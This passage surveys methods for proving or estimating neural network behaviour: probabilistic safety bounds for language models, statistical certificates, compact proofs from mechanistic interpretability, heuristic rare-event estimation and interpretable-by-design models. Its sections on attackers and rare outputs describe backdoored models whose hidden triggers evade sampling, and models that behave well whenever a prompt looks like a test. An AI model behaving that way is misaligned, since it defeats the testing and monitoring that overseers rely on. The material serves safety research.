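| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. BEAVER proved 279 toxicity prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B. A verifier that drew random responses and added up their exact probabilities proved only 34, although it ran the model more than four times as often.

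"Safe" is a weak verdict here because it allows one bad response in ten. To prove a much lower rate, the verifier would have to account for nearly all of the probability, which is spread over more possible responses as they get longer. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, and for toxicity and code they left sequences with a probability of 0.001 or less unresolved. If a model had two equally likely choices at every token, there would be 4.3 billion possible 32-token responses, and with that cutoff the verifier would stop after ten tokens.

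The same tool can test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models that draft code before they answer. Among the drafts that passed the code scanner, 22% for one model and 49% for the other still led to a risky verdict on the final answer, so checking the reasoning alone would have missed these failures.

A verifier can also look only for bad responses. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use patterns in the model's internal values to steer the search towards them. The search adds up the exact probabilities of the bad responses it finds, so the total is a sound lower bound even if the steering is unreliable. In one test, they asked a three-billion-parameter Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. The oracle flagged any response that named one of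 three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no flagged responses and showed only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of one was between 0 and 5.2%. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million.

The true value could still be anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Other researchers estimate the probability of rare outputs without sampling them, but they do not prove their estimates.

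### Sampling from a stated set of prompts

Researchers usually assess many prompts at once by bounding the failure rate from a random sample, as Cao and colleagues did for their drone controllers. For a language model, the sample is drawn from a stated distribution of prompts. If 1,000 prompts produce no failure, the failure rate over that distribution is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. The method needs only the model's responses, so it works for models of any size, including those with secret weights.

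A series of certifiers called QuaCer and LLMCert applies this idea to different properties. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model responds without bias when prompts differ in the demographic group they mention. Other certifiers cover reading comprehension, an agent's choice of tools and harmful answers in long conversations. The conversation certifier links questions with similar meanings into a network and follows random paths through it, so that each path gives a coherent series of questions.

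*Lumos* offers a programming language for describing such distributions. In one example, the image-and-language model Qwen-VL advises a self-driving car on right turns in the rain. The certificate shows with high confidence that at most 10% of the model's responses are safe.

Wadhwa and colleagues combine their exact bounds with sampling, treating the 300 prompts for each property as a random sample from a larger set of requests and hostile instructions. They find with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the email set are risky for each of the five models. This result covers every response to the sampled prompts, including improbable ones, but extending it to the whole set relies on statistical inference.

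Conformal prediction uses sampling to adjust a system's answers rather than to measure its failures. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies it to open-ended answers. Suppose a system splits its answer into claims, gives each one a confidence score and deletes those that score at or below a threshold. The developer checks the system's answers to 99 questions and records the highest score of any false claim in each answer. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. If a new question comes from the same distribution, the score of its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system therefore has at least a 90% chance of deleting every false claim in its answer.

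This guarantee is an average over questions, so a system can reach 90% by always being right on the easiest 80% of questions and right half the time on the rest. The developer can choose the percentage in advance, but a higher one may mean removing most of the answer.

### Attackers and hidden behaviour

A statistical certificate applies to randomly drawn prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts for their effect. With a failure rate of 0.3%, a billion possible prompts can still include 3 million that work, and the attacker needs only one. Including known attacks in the distribution helps, but a new kind of attack may fall outside it. A high certified failure rate is therefore more informative than a low one, because it establishes a real danger, as the result for Qwen-VL does, while a low rate gives no guarantee about prompts outside the distribution.

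Erase-and-check and the method of Emde and colleagues both give guarantees against an attacker who chooses the worst prompt, although the first covers only short additions and the second only individual responses. *Lumos* nevertheless describes statistical certificates as the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed models, on the grounds that some prompt will always cause a failure. That is plausible for a broad property such as harmlessness, but too pessimistic for narrower ones.

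Sampling is even less useful against deliberately hidden behaviour, such as a planted backdoor. If the trigger is one particular string of ten letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. A tester who put a random one into each of a million prompts would have about a 7 in a billion chance of finding it. The model could also respond to something that no test prompt contains, such as a later date, or behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. In both cases it could be certified on any number of samples, because the test distribution doesn't include the prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour.

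## Does understanding how a network works make proofs shorter?

Sampling can miss hidden behaviour, and verifying a network without using any understanding of what its weights compute may require an enormous number of cases. Understanding the network may reduce that number. For example, the tiny network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. A verifier might prove this by splitting into cases for all three ReLUs. But the last two terms always add up to x₂, so the proof only has to consider whether x₁ or x₂ is larger.

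Mechanistic interpretability looks for such insights in trained networks by trying to explain the algorithm that the weights carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned these explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each proof includes a program that computes a number b from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that any network's accuracy is at least its b. It also includes a record of the program's run on one particular network, so the proof's length roughly matches the program's running time.

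A program that always returns 0% as its lower bound on accuracy is fast and never wrong, but useless. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but takes far too long for realistic networks. A good explanation of how the network works makes it possible to write a program that is much faster than this exhaustive check and still returns a high bound. If the explanation is wrong, the bound gets worse but remains true. The length of the proof and the tightness of its bound therefore measure how good the explanation is, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

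### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention layer and no ReLUs. On average, the models were correct on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

The networks all work in much the same way. The attention layer gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1, so 42 gets about 12 times the weight of 40. Each number then raises the score of its own value as an answer, in proportion to its weight, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. This second step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

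A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. A shorter one exploits the way attention combines numbers. Pick any wrong answer, and let g(t) be the weight of the number t multiplied by the lead that t gives this wrong answer over the right one. Leaving aside some small terms, the wrong answer wins only if the sum of these values is positive. For the sequence (17, 42, 5, 30), the sum is

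g(17) + g(42) + g(5) + g(30) = ½[2g(17) + g(42) + g(30)] + ½[2g(5) + g(42) + g(30)].

The brackets are the sums for (17, 42, 17, 30) and (5, 42, 5, 30). If the network outputs 42 for both sequences, both brackets are negative for every wrong answer, so it also outputs 42 for the original sequence.

The program therefore only has to check sequences that contain at most one value besides the largest number and the last one. (The last number is special because the network reads off its answer there.) It assumes the least favourable order each time. You can count the cases for a given largest number m:

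- If the last number is also m, the other three can all be m, or one, two or three of them can be copies of a smaller number, for which there are m choices. That makes 1 + 3m cases.
- If the last number is smaller, there are m choices for it. For each of them, the other three can all be m, or one or two of them can be copies of a smaller number. That makes m(1 + 2m) cases.

The total is 2m² + 4m + 1, and summing this for m from 0 to 63 gives 178,816. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

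Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since attention rises with size, the program can treat all numbers far enough below the largest as a group. It assumes that the group draws as much attention, and does as much harm, as any of its members could. It counts a sequence as an error if another number comes too close to the largest without equalling it. This leaves at most 6,301 cases.

| Proof | Cases | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
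|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 178,816 | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers as a group | at most 6,301 | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a quicker but cruder bound on the attention scores | at most 6,301 | about 2 million | 31.6% |

The average bound of 70.2% depends on knowing which quantities barely vary. Suppose the program needs the lowest value of p(x, y) + q(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. Let p be y plus or minus up to 0.1, and q be −y plus or minus up to 0.1, with y between 0 and 10. The sum never falls below −0.2. If the program minimises p and q separately, it uses a different y for each and gets −10.2. If it instead averages p over x, minimises the sum of that average and q, and bounds the small remainder of p separately, the result is at worst −0.4. Without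 this trick, the average bound falls to 34.9%.

The reduction in computation grows with the length of the sequence. For 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, while the true accuracy, estimated from sampling, was about 99.5%.

These experiments support the claim that understanding shortens proofs, with some reservations. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table of about a billion unexplained numbers, whereas the shorter proofs leave only 4,000 to 16,000 unexplained. Among proofs of equal length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, although even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation. Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but had looser bounds,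 because shortening a proof discards detail. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly everything in the product. The rest looks like random noise, but a proof has to allow for the most damage it could do.

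In one network, the noise changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one step changes its score by about 7 in the same units, so the noise is harmless. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is what a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding the noise from the separate matrices:

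| Method | Bound on the noise |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Remove the two strongest patterns from each matrix, then bound differences within rows | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest factors by which the matrices can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the matrices' overall sizes (the square root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

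The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so a bound of 2,732 would be too loose to show any of the mechanism's effect. Interval bounds grow too large for a similar reason.

These errors come from four matrices in a one-layer network, and a large language model has thousands. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. The errors cancel because nothing aligns them, and that is hard to prove without doing the whole calculation. If they are right, even a researcher who understood everything systematic about a network could not write a short proof about it.

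### Permutations and clock arithmetic

Compact proofs have been more successful as a test of explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had examined such networks and described different algorithms.

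Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had overlooked. They then wrote a program that uses an explanation of the network to build an idealised version of it. The program computes the right answer's lead in the idealised version and bounds how much the real scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and no score differs by more than 2, the right answer still leads by at least 1 in the real network.

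With the new explanation, the program ran three times as fast as a brute-force check and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. For the other 55%, a low bound could mean that the explanation doesn't fit or that the program's estimates are too crude.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers with a layer of ReLUs, which the model for the four-number task lacked. These transformers add two numbers a and b as on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks turn numbers into angles, but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box and run it on every input.

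Yip and colleagues explained the layer as a way of computing an area. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer and w is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. In the network they examined most closely, the neurons for one value of w had angles φ about 0.054 apart on average. The curve's slope is at most 2, so if the spacing were perfectly even, the rectangles would miss the true area by at most 0.17, compared with a peak of 0.67. The real spacing is uneven, but the explanation still gave useful error bounds without running the layer on every pair. These bounds concern how well the layer approximates the integral, and do not amount to a proof of the whole network's accuracy.

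A computer can check the 14,400 pairs of permutations, or the 3,481 pairs of numbers on the clock, almost instantly, so nobody needs a compact proof to trust these networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) instead presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations, which researchers must first find by other means.

### Assuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, is pursuing this idea. It describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it is willing to do without proofs.

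Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose treating quantities as independent until someone points out a reason why they are not. This can give a much smaller estimate than a proof can guarantee. If 10,000 errors are each equal to +0.01 or −0.01, a proof has to allow for a total of 100, in case they all have the same sign, but if they are independent, the total is typically about 1.

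The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a numerical example. A program classifies an AI system's outputs as catastrophic if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Directly estimating the probability that all three conditions occur together would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. If someone then shows that the first two conditions always occur together, the estimate rises a millionfold, to 10⁻¹². Discoveries like this can always overturn a heuristic argument, but they can't invalidate a correct proof.

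Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a calculation and a list of such arguments and returns a best guess. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts every sensible use of the presumption without accepting spurious arguments. For instance, an unscrupulous adviser could mention only those connections that lower the estimated risk.

The center also uses surprise accounting to judge explanations that are not proofs. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation plus whatever remains surprising once you accept it. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of one coin flip. Suppose a circuit with ten on/off inputs returns 1 for all 1,024 combinations. With no explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 1,024 bits.

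Now someone notices that the circuit returns "a or b", and that b is always the opposite of a because both come from the same input. If b could have come from any of the ten inputs, either directly or reversed, this coincidence accounts for log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Nothing else is surprising, so the total falls from 1,024 bits to 4.3. Testing all the combinations would prove the same fact but leave 1,024 coincidences unexplained.

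A partial explanation still gets some credit. An explanation that made each result 99% likely would prove nothing about any single input, but it would leave only about 15 bits to account for, plus the bits needed to state the explanation itself.

### Estimating an average without sampling

In 2025 the center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which the center admits it can't define exactly. Roughly, the method can't rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose an estimator starts from an estimate of 0, has no information about the network's structure, and checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, all of which give an output of 1. Random sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator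 returns 100/2ⁿ unless something in the network's structure justifies a higher value.

One such method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of the whole range of inputs through the network instead of individual inputs. For example, if the input z of a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 3,400 values of z for a typical error of 0.01. In a deeper network, the values after the first layer no longer follow a bell curve, so the method tracks the most important departures from it, which are called cumulants.

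In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that mechanistic estimation beat sampling on networks with random weights. For networks n neurons wide and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while mechanistic estimation takes time at most proportional to n/ε², as long as ε is not too small for the width. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, mechanistic estimation sometimes reached the same accuracy as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The center has not optimised its software, so the method often still takes longer to run than sampling.

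The advantage is greater for rare events. The method could sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100N) with an error of less than 30%, using as much arithmetic as N samples would take. Those N samples would most likely not include such an event.

All these networks were untrained. Their weights were independent random numbers, so the presumption of independence fits them unusually well, but training creates structure that violates it. The Alignment Research Center plans to follow the training process and collect "advice" for the estimator about each new piece of structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of the center's researchers, says that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

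### Estimating rare outputs

If a failure occurs once in a billion responses, a service that gives a billion responses a day should expect one every day. A rare failure can also become much more common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to estimate such probabilities in small transformers with one to four layers. They asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice when prompts are drawn from a stated distribution. If the token never appears in the samples, sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

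They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for prompts that make the token more likely, samples them more often than the stated distribution does, and corrects for this. If it draws a prompt a million times too often, each occurrence counts a millionth as much.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary prompts and extends the pattern of its internal values to cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a token's score is on average 6 below the best alternative, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1. If the gap follows a bell curve, the token scores highest with a probability of about one in a billion. Another version splits the internal values into two parts and assumes they are independent, so it can combine 1,000 samples of each part into a million artificial samples.

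Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. That is awkward for the center's programme, because importance sampling depends on finding prompts that trigger the behaviour. It would fail on a well-hidden backdoor, where an estimate would be most useful. Extrapolation doesn't need to find these prompts, but it can underestimate the risk by a large factor if extreme values are more common than a bell curve predicts.

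A newer method breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. If a tenth of prompts bring the token's score to a first level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on, then the probability of reaching the eighth level is 10⁻⁸. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such levels and adapts them to the model during estimation. It also proposes a new way to score estimates, since underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates waste effort on false alarms.

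### What an estimate gives up

A sound bound can be loose, but it never overstates how safe a network is, as a heuristic estimate can. Even for random networks, the center's theorem limits only the average error over many networks, so the estimate for any one network may be far off. The worst case is a network that someone has designed to make the estimate wrong.

The center replies that good estimates may be possible even where proof is out of reach. Its example is counting the numbers that have an even number of prime factors. If each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of them, independently of other numbers, then about half of all numbers below a large limit should have an even number. Up to 100, the count is 49. A 19th-century mathematician could have made this estimate without being able to prove it. The center also argues that if an estimate is badly wrong, there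 must be a structural reason, which someone could point out and the estimator could then use. It calls this the no-coincidence principle.

The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, finding the reason might be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, nobody could recover the structure from the finished network. This is why the center wants to monitor training from the start. Its method would then do little for customers who receive only the weights, even though they have the most reason to want a guarantee.

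For now, these estimates are more an alternative to testing than to proof, and like testing, they can't rule out rare disasters. An estimator that worked on trained networks could indicate dangers that no test had triggered, but it would not prove that there were none.

### The prospects for a full explanation

Compact proofs for large models would need far more complete explanations than any that exist. Gross and colleagues leave open whether interpretability can supply them, and recent decisions by leading researchers are discouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning away from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Neel Nanda had already described a similar change in his own team's work in the talk *Our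 Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. For example, Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity this way. The company already uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A monitor can be useful if it catches only some of the problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation omits. A translation that captured 95% of a model's activity could be very informative and still give no useful bound, because the remaining 5% might determine the output. Better translations alone will therefore not lead to compact proofs.

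The change affects the Alignment Research Center's approach less, because its explanations are meant for an algorithm and may be as large and unreadable as the network itself. Researchers who want explanations that people can read and check may do better to change the network, for instance by training transformers in which most of the weights are zero.

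## Do networks designed to be readable come with guarantees?

A model is interpretable by design if its developers restrict its structure before training so that people can read how it decides. Only some of these restrictions also lead to proofs, so a model can be easy to read even though nobody has proved anything about it. Some models name the concepts behind every answer, but the network that computes these concepts is as opaque as any other. Proofs can also cover models that nobody can read. No one could follow the calculations of a network with a billion nonnegative weights and ReLU activations, yet its output can never fall when one of its inputs rises.

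### Rudin's argument

Many developers train an opaque model and then build a second, simpler one to explain it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that they should use a readable model from the start. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, so a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

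One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes are about as accurate. Anyone could check these rules for every combination of the two numbers, a few thousand cases in all. With 130 inputs, there would be about 10³⁹ combinations even if each input had only two possible values. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, and a proof about the model would not detect it.

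Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms could.

This argument is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or token means little on its own. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Designs for images and text usually keep a neural network and restrict only part of it.

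### Additive and monotonic models

An additive model has the form

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each fᵢ can be any curve, so people can read the model by plotting n curves. It is also easy to verify, because each input affects only one term. The largest output over a box of inputs is exactly b plus the sum of the terms' maxima. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same calculation gave 4 instead of the true maximum of 2, because both terms depend on the same inputs. If an additive model has 20 inputs that can each take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, but a verifier can find the largest output from the 200 values of the individual terms.

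The drawback is that inputs can't interact. Suppose that two drugs are harmless separately and dangerous together. Every additive model satisfies

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0),

where 1 means that the patient takes the drug. If the model correctly gives a risk of 0 for each drug alone and for neither, it must also give 0 for both together.

In a monotonic network, the output never falls when certain inputs rise. The simplest way to build one is to forbid negative weights. If an input rises, no neuron's value in the first layer can fall, so none in the second can, and so on up to the output. This proof needs no verifier and works for a network of any size, however it was trained. It also gives exact bounds on the output over any box of inputs from two runs, one with every input at its lowest value and one with every input at its highest.

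A developer can limit the restriction to some of the inputs. For example, a bank could forbid negative weights on every path from the income input to the output, which would guarantee that a higher income never lowers a credit score.

Forbidding negative weights also limits what a ReLU network can compute. Its output can rise faster and faster but never level off, because a function such as min(x, 1) = x − ReLU(x − 1) needs a negative weight. Neurons with the activation min(z, 0), which also never decreases, solve this problem. Rudin describes models of this kind as only lightly constrained and far from fully transparent. Monotonicity can therefore be guaranteed even in a network that is barely readable. The guarantee is better suited to credit scoring than to classifying photographs, since there is no reason a brighter pixel should always make "dog" more likely.

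### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes its decision in two stages. One network scores the input on named concepts, such as "black wings", and another predicts the answer, such as the species of a bird, from these scores alone. People can correct a concept's score and see how the answer changes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

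If the second stage is a weighted sum, it is an additive model, and its properties are easy to prove. A developer could prove, for instance, that a higher score for bone spurs never lowers the predicted risk of arthritis. But this proof takes the concept score as given. The first stage, which computes that score from the X-ray, is still an ordinary network, and proving that it detects every bone spur would require a formal definition of how bone spurs look in pixels.

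The scores can also contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* with two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the task of computing "c₁ or c₂". When they trained both stages together, the score for c₁ also depended on c₂ and on the right answer.

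To see why this helps the model, suppose the score for c₁ is 0.1 when both concepts are absent and 0.4 when only c₂ is present. A person would read both scores as "c₁ is absent", but the second stage can distinguish them and compute the answer from this score alone. If c₁ and c₂ are independent coin flips, the true value of c₁ provides only 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the answer, while the leaky score provides all of them.

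Leakage can make a correct proof irrelevant. Someone might prove that the second stage answers "no" when both concept scores are 0, but the scores it receives in practice might be 0.1 and 0.4. Extending the property to all scores below 0.5 may make it false, because the model has learned to respond differently to different scores in that range.

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1. With ten concepts, a verifier can then check the second stage on all 1,024 combinations. Preventing leakage reduces accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers. In a leaky model, the score for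 aggressiveness may also encode signs of spread, and a doctor who corrects that score would unknowingly change that information too.

Concept embedding models replace each concept's score with a vector, and they often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Parisini and colleagues attribute this accuracy mainly to extra information about the task that the vectors carry. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that these models may be less interpretable than simple bottlenecks.

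Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Methods that find concepts automatically haven't solved this, and the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. On this view, a model should be judged by whether its answers improve when people correct its concepts, and developers can train for that directly. This is a sensible standard for a tool that assists a doctor, but it measures average improvement on test cases and provides no guarantee for an individual patient.

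### A concept model with eight billion parameters

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a language model built on this idea, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents as the first inherently interpretable one. Just before the model chooses its next tokens, it splits its internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model found during training, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score of each token y splits the same way:

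score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y),

where W(y) is the token's list of weights. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* stresses that this split is exact.

The decomposition is exact, but this proves little, because ε is defined as h − k − u and the parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. The evidence that the concepts matter is empirical. On average, 88% of the total size of the three contributions comes from concepts, but this includes the unnamed ones. Removing the remainder would have raised the share to 100%, but it reduced the model's abilities too much. Guide Labs also asked people to name concepts from lists of typical words, and these people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases.

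Steerling-8B scored 51.6% on average across seven benchmarks. Six ordinary models of similar size, which took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. They also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without concepts and found that the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with scale. That trend may look somewhat better than it should, because the concept library takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B, which puts the smallest concept models at a greater disadvantage.

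The release announcement suggested that controlling concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples. Developers can suppress a concept by lowering the scores of its associated words by an exactly known amount, but the model can still discuss the topic in other words. When Guide Labs tried to make the model express chosen concepts, a judge model gave the results an average of 1.25 out of 2 for the concept's presence and 1.06 out of 2 for text quality. This control is useful but not a guarantee. Most of the eight billion parameters also belong to an ordinary transformer whose calculations remain opaque. Guide Labs says that its definition of interpretability covers only specified questions about an output, not every neuron.

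### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers instead tried to make the internal calculations readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

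They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of neurons and other internal values that could do the task while everything else was held at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

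Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a simple list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also had the problem with long lists.

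Reading the circuit therefore led directly to counterexamples. This is valuable, but the counterexamples also show that a simple, understandable circuit can implement an unreliable method.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to become as capable as frontier models. They suggest training sparse models to mirror a large model on a narrow range of important tasks, such as those involving deception, and have tried this on small models with some success.

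### Does a simple circuit guarantee the behaviour?

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits experimentally. A circuit still did its task when they fixed the rest of the network at its average values, and the network did badly when they removed the circuit. They did not prove that the circuit determines the answer for every input, and they acknowledge that fixing values at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

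Holding the rest of the network fixed hides its effect on the answer. When the model runs normally, many small effects from outside the circuit could add up and reverse the answer, and a guarantee has to rule this out for every input. The same kind of leftover noise was the main obstacle to short proofs about ordinary transformers.

The circuits also only had to meet a target for average loss, usually 0.15. A circuit could meet that target by giving the right answer a probability of 86% on every input, or by giving it a probability near 100% on most inputs and getting a few wrong.

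Later work has both supported and questioned these interpretations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation from one task may not hold for another. Jacob Drori replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), but also presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the model computes.

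Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed most of the weights of trained vision transformers, and the circuits looked far simpler. But when it required circuits to reproduce their models equally well, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than those of the original models.

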